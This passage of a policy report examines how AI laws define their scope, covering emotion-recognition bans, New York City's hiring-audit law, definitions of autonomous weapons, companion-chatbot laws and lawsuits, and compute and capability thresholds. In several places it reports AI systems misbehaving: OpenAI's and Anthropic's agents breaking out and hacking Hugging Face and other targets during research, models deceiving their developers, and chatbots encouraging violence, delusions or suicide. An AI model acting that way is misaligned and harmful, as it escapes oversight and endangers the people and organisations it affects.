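The Commission may now argue the same point in formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of both companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. That theory helps the Commission because it concerns what the companies did to foresee and contain the danger,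 not whether they meant the agents to get out.

Penalties can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The AI Office can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, but these powers would achieve little against a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can simply say it has shut the model down and moved on to another.

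The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies. It could open proceedings in December or wait until January.

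## Which narrower AI rules assumed abilities that products lacked, or overlooked ones they had?

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school. When the ban took effect in February 2025, many psychologists doubted that such software could do what its sellers promised. Rules like this one, which cover a single use of AI, are easier to judge than the whole Act because researchers can test whether products have the ability the rule assumes.

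### Reading emotions from faces

Sellers of emotion-recognition software have generally assumed that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. Microsoft once offered a service that it said could detect anger, contempt, disgust and other states in video, and it described the matching expressions as universal. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research behind this assumption. They asked whether a scowl is a *reliable* sign of anger, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and a *specific* one, meaning that people who are not angry rarely do.

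Reliability was better than chance but low. The review cites a combined analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, who made the expected face in about 19 percent of emotional episodes. Two studies of victorious judo fighters looked for the eye-wrinkling smile that supposedly marks real happiness. In one study 8 of 55 winners produced it, and in the other 25 of 119 did. The smile depended more on whether fighters were interacting with an audience than on how happy they were.

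Most studies did not measure specificity, which an employer would need to know because the software infers the feeling from the face. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, and says they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Suppose that office workers are angry 5 percent of the time, and that they scowl 5 percent of the time when they are not. In 1,000 observations, they would scowl about 12 times in anger and 48 times for other reasons. If software detected every scowl and labeled it anger, about four in five of those labels would be wrong.

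Later research has not supported the simple version of the idea. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors posing for detailed scenarios showed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with at least moderate reliability and specificity. A small user study, *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), compared a facial-recognition module's output with what users said they felt. In five of the eight cases where users reported paying attention, the module detected disgust.

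Faces do carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Voices and words carry some information too. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' judgments of recorded speech could predict how the speakers themselves reported feeling. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0 for how calm or excited people felt and about 0.3 for how positive or negative they felt. The second score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something that mattered to them personally. Reading a worker's face during a routine meeting is probably closer to the harder case, where the topic matters less to the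 speaker.

The European Commission's *Recital 44*, part of the preamble to the AI Act, gives two kinds of reason for the ban. The scientific reason is that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and do not generalise well across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues used much the same criteria. The other reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor. The ban exempts systems for medical or safety purposes.

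If the software improved, the scientific objection would weaken, but an employer who could really read workers' moods would intrude on them even more, so there would still be a reason for the ban. Banning software that doesn't work also makes sense if people will act on the claim that it does. A company can reject an applicant for seeming angry, whether or not the applicant was.

The ban's limits are harder to defend. It does not cover the police or border guards. Before the Act was adopted, Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported criticism of this gap, citing an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for travellers. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow software to infer a worker's mood from the text of an email, although language models have become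 good at this.

### Rules that assume the product works

Many AI policies skip the question of whether a product works and go straight to whether people use it fairly. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call this the functionality assumption. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups:

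- Some tasks are impossible. Researchers have claimed to detect criminality from a photograph of a face, but there is no plausible connection between the two.
- Some systems are badly engineered. Idaho calculated disability assistance with a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors.
- Some fail in use. Las Vegas police ran unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches.
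- Some sellers mislead their customers. ScaleFactor advertised AI bookkeeping, but according to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

Raji and colleagues apply the same criticism to the first draft of the AI Act. They acknowledge that it required some performance checks, but endorse an earlier judgment that the main dangers it addressed, including manipulative systems and emotion categorisation, "border on the fantastical". They suggest consumer-protection law as a remedy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading product claim without proving intent to deceive. It did so in 2024 against Evolv, which had sold schools AI scanners that supposedly told weapons from harmless objects.

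This approach handles imagined capabilities without requiring lawmakers to predict anything, because sellers have to justify their own advertising. It works less well when a product causes harm by doing what its advertisement promises. Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of AI systems extremely premature. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 weakened that part of their argument, but their evidence about hiring, policing and benefits software does not depend on it.

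### New York City's hiring law

Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring software usually compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and rarely check whether it selects good employees. New York City had just mandated that kind of audit in Local Law 144. The law, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants.

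The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require a test of whether the tool works, so software that chose applicants at random should still score very well.

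The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions.

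For *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known study of the law, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports.

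These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which outsiders had no way to check. The study calls this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers also had a reason not to publish, because an unfavourable audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

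Researchers still found few audits after the first few months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of these companies used software to track applicants, though much of that software would not meet the city's definition.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters were misdirected and never reached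 the department responsible for enforcement. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement would help, but it would not change the city's definition, which was written for software that decides, or nearly decides, who gets a job. *Null Compliance* found no vendor offering to replace human judgment in hiring completely. Software that ranks a thousand applications before a recruiter looks at the top twenty can greatly affect who gets hired, yet the employer can still truthfully say that a person made the decision.

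### How much a machine must do by itself

Nevada made the opposite mistake in its 2011 law on driverless cars, which required too little of the machine. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the law defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Automatic braking fits that description, and the definition didn't specify how much of the driving the car had to do, or for how long.

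The replacement law covers cars that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. It also lists features that do not by themselves bring a car under the law, such as emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The list will need updating, but the general test can still exclude a new assistance feature that is not on it. Nevada noticed the problem quickly because the first definition threatened carmakers and drivers, who had good reason to complain.

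People have less reason to complain about a definition when it covers no existing system. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would have to work out what its commanders wanted and choose how to achieve it. According to the document, it would in effect be self-aware. A machine that followed programmed rules counted only as "automated". Under this definition, British ministers could easily promise never to build fully autonomous weapons, because nobody knew how to build them.

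Weapons that chose their own targets already existed. Royal Navy ships carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without further orders. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. Neither weapon understands a commander's intent, and whether they count as autonomous depends on the definition.

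| Definition | What the weapon must be able to do | Is a Phalanx autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action | No |
| China's paper for UN talks, 2018 | Act with no human control and no way to stop it, and develop beyond what people expect, among other things | No |
| US Defense Department directive, 2012, updated 2023 | Select and attack targets without further action by an operator | Yes |
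| Working text in the UN talks, 2024–25 | Identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention | Yes |

In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence said the British definition was out of step with most other governments' and made it harder for the country to take part in the international debate. The committee asked the government to bring the definition into line, but the Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change it. By 2023 the government was avoiding an official definition. A second Lords committee urged it to adopt one, but the government declined.

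A high bar has a reasonable motive. A treaty that banned every weapon capable of choosing a target might leave sailors unable to stop a missile that arrives faster than they can react. Britain also has to review the legality of any new weapon, however it classifies the weapon. But the American directive has a better way to protect ship defences. It counts the Phalanx as autonomous but exempts supervised defensive systems like it from the special approval that other autonomous weapons need. Officials can narrow or widen an exemption as weapons change. The British definition gave officials no category for a machine that selects its own targets without understanding why.

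### Companions

People were becoming attached to machines with very little understanding while lawmakers worried about ones that understood too much. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

California's first chatbot law, which took effect in 2019, prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The first draft of the AI Act similarly required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine. But users of Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, knew it was a machine and confided in it anyway. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending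 to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion, whose replies had encouraged him.

Chatbots could therefore sustain intimate conversations, and were doing so, before ChatGPT existed. No AI law dealt with this, so regulators had to use general laws. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, but the legal grounds were privacy violations, including the lack of a valid basis for handling children's data. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Privacy law let the authority act quickly, but it would have been less useful against a company that checked ages properly and handled data lawfully while its chatbot gave dangerous advice.

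American families turned to tort law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive business practices. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court decided either question.

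In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, brought a similar case against OpenAI. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The FTC then ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

New York had passed a companion law that May, as part of its state budget, and California followed in October. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human, while California requires regular reminders for users the company knows are minors. California lets injured users sue, but New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

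The Raine case shows why the two laws' different triggers matter. New York covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. California covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. This test is vaguer, but it is a much better fit for a homework assistant that becomes a confidant. New York came close to repeating the EU's mistake of classifying a general-purpose system by what its maker intended.

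Some critics think even these laws came too soon. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, say that the urge to regulate tools such as AI companions cuts short the period in which people learn how to handle them. They would rely mainly on courts, which can apply old ideas like negligence and defective design to new products. The Florida ruling partly supports them, since the judge let the case proceed without needing a chatbot statute. But such a lawsuit begins after somebody has been hurt, and a private settlement leaves other companies unsure of their duties. The legislatures also did not act in haste, since they passed their laws about eight years after Replika's launch and more than two years after the Italian order.

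General law has remained important since the new statutes took effect. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Because the safety allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, the states do not have to show that ChatGPT meets any definition of a companion.

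## What do training-compute thresholds catch and miss?

New York's companion law covers chatbots according to how companies designed them, and California's according to what the chatbots can do. For the most powerful general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and American lawmakers set theirs ten times as high, at 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were below the American threshold.

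### Why lawmakers counted operations

In 2023 officials wanted to hear about dangerous models before companies released them, and if possible before they trained them. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much compute a training run will take, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. After the run, it can calculate the total from its own records.

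Compute also seemed to predict ability. In 2020 a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, working with OpenAI, found that language models got better at predicting text along a smooth curve as training compute grew more than a millionfold. Nobody could tell from the curve when a model would learn to write a computer virus, but it suggested that the models trained with the most compute would be the most capable. They would also be the most expensive, so a high threshold would exempt universities and small firms.

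Outsiders can estimate the figure for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case only those count.

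Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's. The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to bring the same model up to California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. Suppose the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. Generating takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, which adds 1.6 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 4 × 10^25. California's law counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether generating the attempts is part of the training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is clearer,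 because it counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

### One number, several kinds of duty

| Rule | Which models | Main consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
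| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, with the heaviest duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
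| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26, from companies with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 (presumed), or designated by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, protection against theft | In force since August 2025 for new models |

When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, no known model had reached its main threshold for training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The drafters were therefore regulating models they expected but had not yet seen. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first public model above the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month after President Trump revoked the order. But companies had to report training runs they were planning,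 so the threshold may have had some effect before anyone released a model that crossed it.

The order set a lower threshold for biology because a model that designs proteins can be worrying at a small fraction of a chatbot's size. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, ESM3, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the order's biological threshold and a hundredth of its main one. California's current law has no separate threshold for such models.

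*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, was the most demanding of the American texts. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

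Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties, mostly concerning disclosure. The full text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines two kinds of company. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that adapts somebody else's frontier model is neither, unless it has used that much compute itself.

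Most of the duties then attach to particular models. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but only if a frontier model was involved. The same company can therefore have all these duties for one model and almost none for another.

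The Legislature left this gap deliberately. Late amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. In the Act's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and could need another law.

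New York's legislature had first measured a developer's size differently, by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute for its frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. All three states regulate through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

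The EU's line works differently because it is only a presumption. The Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that crosses 10^25, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, and may consider the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

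The Chinese model R1 is an early example of why the Commission might need that power. DeepSeek built it in January 2025 from its V3 model, with comparatively little extra training. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and programming, with about a third of the compute needed for the EU's presumption and a thirtieth of the American figure.

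### How a fixed line drifts

R1 was an early sign of *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today takes:

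- 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25, a year from now
- 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years

After one year, the compute needed to train the model is well below California's threshold but still above the EU's. After two years, it is below both. If a model took 10^26 operations to train on the day Newsom signed SB 53, matching its ability would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^25 by the time of Anthropic's disclosure, 14 months later.

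The sixfold figure is an average over many kinds of improvement, not a fixed rate. Ho and others had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained at California's threshold would take 3.5 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.3 × 10^25 after two. The threshold would still come to miss models as capable as those it covers now, but more slowly.

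Many people expected thresholds to catch too many models instead. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep", because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so more models would cross the line. The forecast was reasonable, since Anthropic had said in March 2025 that future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). It came true in Europe, where only one or two known models were above 10^25 when negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that there were more than thirty.

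Officials face opposing arguments about where to set the threshold, and falling costs are a reason to raise it. The kind of chip most developers used in 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, but about $70 million at $1 an hour, which many more companies can afford. SB 1047 would have adjusted for this automatically, because it covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million. The $70 million run would have been exempt despite using the same number of operations.

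More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because a model that took 10^26 operations to train last year may take a sixth of that now and be just as dangerous. Whether lawmakers should lower it depends on the purpose of the law. If they want to watch only the few companies at the frontier, they can let the threshold rise with those companies' spending. If they are worried about a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, they have to lower it every year. SB 53 has both aims. Its findings refer to "the very most advanced" systems, but it defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

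American officials had a similar problem with the MTOPS limits on computer exports, but nearly all the pressure was to raise them. Doing so at least kept the limits above the performance of computers sold in ordinary shops. For AI models, both raising and lowering the threshold have drawbacks.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on compute and ability, co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which needs a great many experiments besides the final training run.

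SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a figure for the original run alone could understate the compute the law counts. Anthropic's figure apparently covers both stages. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If that is right, the company's count should be close to the law's.

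Anthropic remains subject to SB 53, because "most" implies that at least one model was above the line, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several Opus models did not. SB 53 still requires Anthropic to have a published framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about doing so. The company must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its frontier models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets and reports to the state in writing. This requirement matters if its strongest unreleased models are also its largest.

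The law requires much less of Anthropic for a Claude model below the line. Anthropic need not apply the framework to it or publish a report when releasing it. If something goes badly wrong with the model, Anthropic is "encouraged, but not required" under the Act to tell the state. Anthropic already published long safety reports on its models before SB 53 existed and still does, so the public may not have lost any information yet. But reporting on these models is voluntary again, and the Legislature passed the Act because it thought voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient.

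The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure, because only the developer can measure it easily. Outsiders have to infer it from prices, chip purchases and speed, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Nesov had put the early training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, and revised the estimate after the disclosure. A Californian official using the same public evidence would have wrongly thought that the law covered some models.

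Even an accurate count depends on the precision of the numbers used in training, which has little to do with danger. The Act counts every "integer or floating-point" operation the same, whether it uses 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and on one recent Nvidia design more than four times as fast, according to Nesov. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore double its count and cross the threshold with the same chips in the same number of days. The old MTOPS formula did adjust for the length of the numbers.

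A lower compute threshold would not have fixed everything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is unsurprising however much compute the models had used, because the Act's definition of an incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, apart from one clause about models that deceive their own developer. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting other than at a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

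In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model for those standards, a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations will be exempt from binding safety rules as well as the duty to publish.

### What the count leaves out

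Training-compute thresholds cover only the compute used to train a model, but its abilities also depend on how people run it. Modern models can work on a problem for hours, try many approaches and check their own answers. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that letting agents use more compute during a test changes how capable they appear and how hard a task they can solve.

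Even if lawmakers added the compute used to run a model to its training count, the total would barely change. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with 200 billion active parameters, writes 10 million tokens while working on one difficult task. Running it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^18 operations, which is one six-millionth of the compute used to train it. A thousand times as much computation on the task would still add only one six-thousandth to the total. The developer may not know about this computation if the user runs a downloaded copy.

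*Distillation* is a more direct way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one without having to repeat it. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. This model got 72.6 percent of the problems right on a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples, got 47 percent. Alibaba had used about 18 trillion tokens to train the original model, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and distillation added very little to that.

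Lawmakers have tried to account for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have covered a serious commercial effort but probably not DeepSeek's small one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also helps by counting the compute used to generate training data. But generating 800,000 answers takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training the model that writes them, so a distilled model can still stay well below the threshold.

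The software around a model can affect its performance as much as training does. In 2024 a team at Princeton University tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bugs in open-source programs. The model fixed 1.3 percent of the bugs when the team gave it only files found by a search. With SWE-agent, a purpose-built interface for browsing, editing and running code, the same model fixed 12.5 percent. The team had not retrained the model, so its training compute was unchanged.

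SB 1047 dealt with added software better than SB 53 does. It would have covered copies of a frontier model that somebody had "combined with other software", and required developers to test for the risks of giving a model tools. Under SB 53, a company assessing a frontier model should still consider the harm the model could do with tools, since the Act excludes such harm only if the model did not materially contribute to it. But a model below the compute threshold stays outside the Act no matter how much software is added to it.

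### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually treat 10^26 as a first filter, not as the point where danger begins. It picks out models worth a closer look and spares everyone else the work of finding out whether the law applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared for Newsom before SB 53 passed, preferred training compute to other measures of a developer's costs but advised lawmakers to combine it with further criteria. The Assembly committee that first added a revenue test to SB 53 wanted to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to its analysis. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds for giving the law a clear, narrow scope, but says the definition of a frontier model needs work.

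A compute threshold has the advantage of making it clear whom a law covers. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 operations can be certain, without hiring a lawyer, that SB 53 does not apply to it. Under a test based only on dangerous abilities, the laboratory would first have to find out whether its model had any. Most models are far smaller than frontier models, so a threshold excludes nearly all of them without any testing.

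A first filter should select too many models rather than too few, because reviewers can examine a harmless model and drop it, but nobody at the next stage will see a dangerous model that the filter missed. The EU's system roughly follows this principle. Its threshold is low, a developer can argue that a model above it should not be covered, and the Commission can add a model below it. California's threshold is ten times higher, and no official can add a model that falls below it.

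SB 53's revenue test suggests that California could lower the compute threshold without burdening small companies much, because the test already protects them from the heaviest duties. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million has to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the report it publishes with a new model can be short: a website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, the start-ups that the Assembly worried about would mostly have to publish that short report. Anthropic would probably have to report on many more of its models.

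## Can a rule be triggered by what a model can do?

SB 53 applies to models based on a count of operations, but much of what it requires concerns the dangerous things those models might be able to do. The companies that build the models had already organised their own safety policies around dangerous capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to add particular safeguards once a model could do particular dangerous things, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a *capability threshold*.

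Capability thresholds avoid the drift that affects compute thresholds. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it crosses the threshold whether its developer trained it with 10^26 operations or a tenth as many. But it is hard to find out whether a model can do this, because the developer has to infer the ability from tests.

### From a feared ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's work on biological weapons is a useful example because the company published its figures for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The process has four steps:

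1. The company names a dangerous ability. Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon of mass destruction.
2. It chooses tests that stand in for the ability, since nobody can let volunteers build the weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with a model and some without. Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon.
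3. It sets a level. Anthropic reckoned that multiplying novices' success by five would add a significant risk of catastrophe, and that multiplying it by 2.8 or less would be acceptable.
4. It attaches safeguards. Anthropic's were filters to block dangerous conversations about such weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

People who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. That was below the threshold of 2.8, but the margins of error were wide. Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule the ability out, so it applied the safeguards.

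Each step after the first adds a proxy. A written plan stands in for a weapon, but someone could write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory. The numbers 5 and 2.8 came from a rough estimate of how many people might try. Still, these proxies are much closer to the danger than a count of arithmetic operations.

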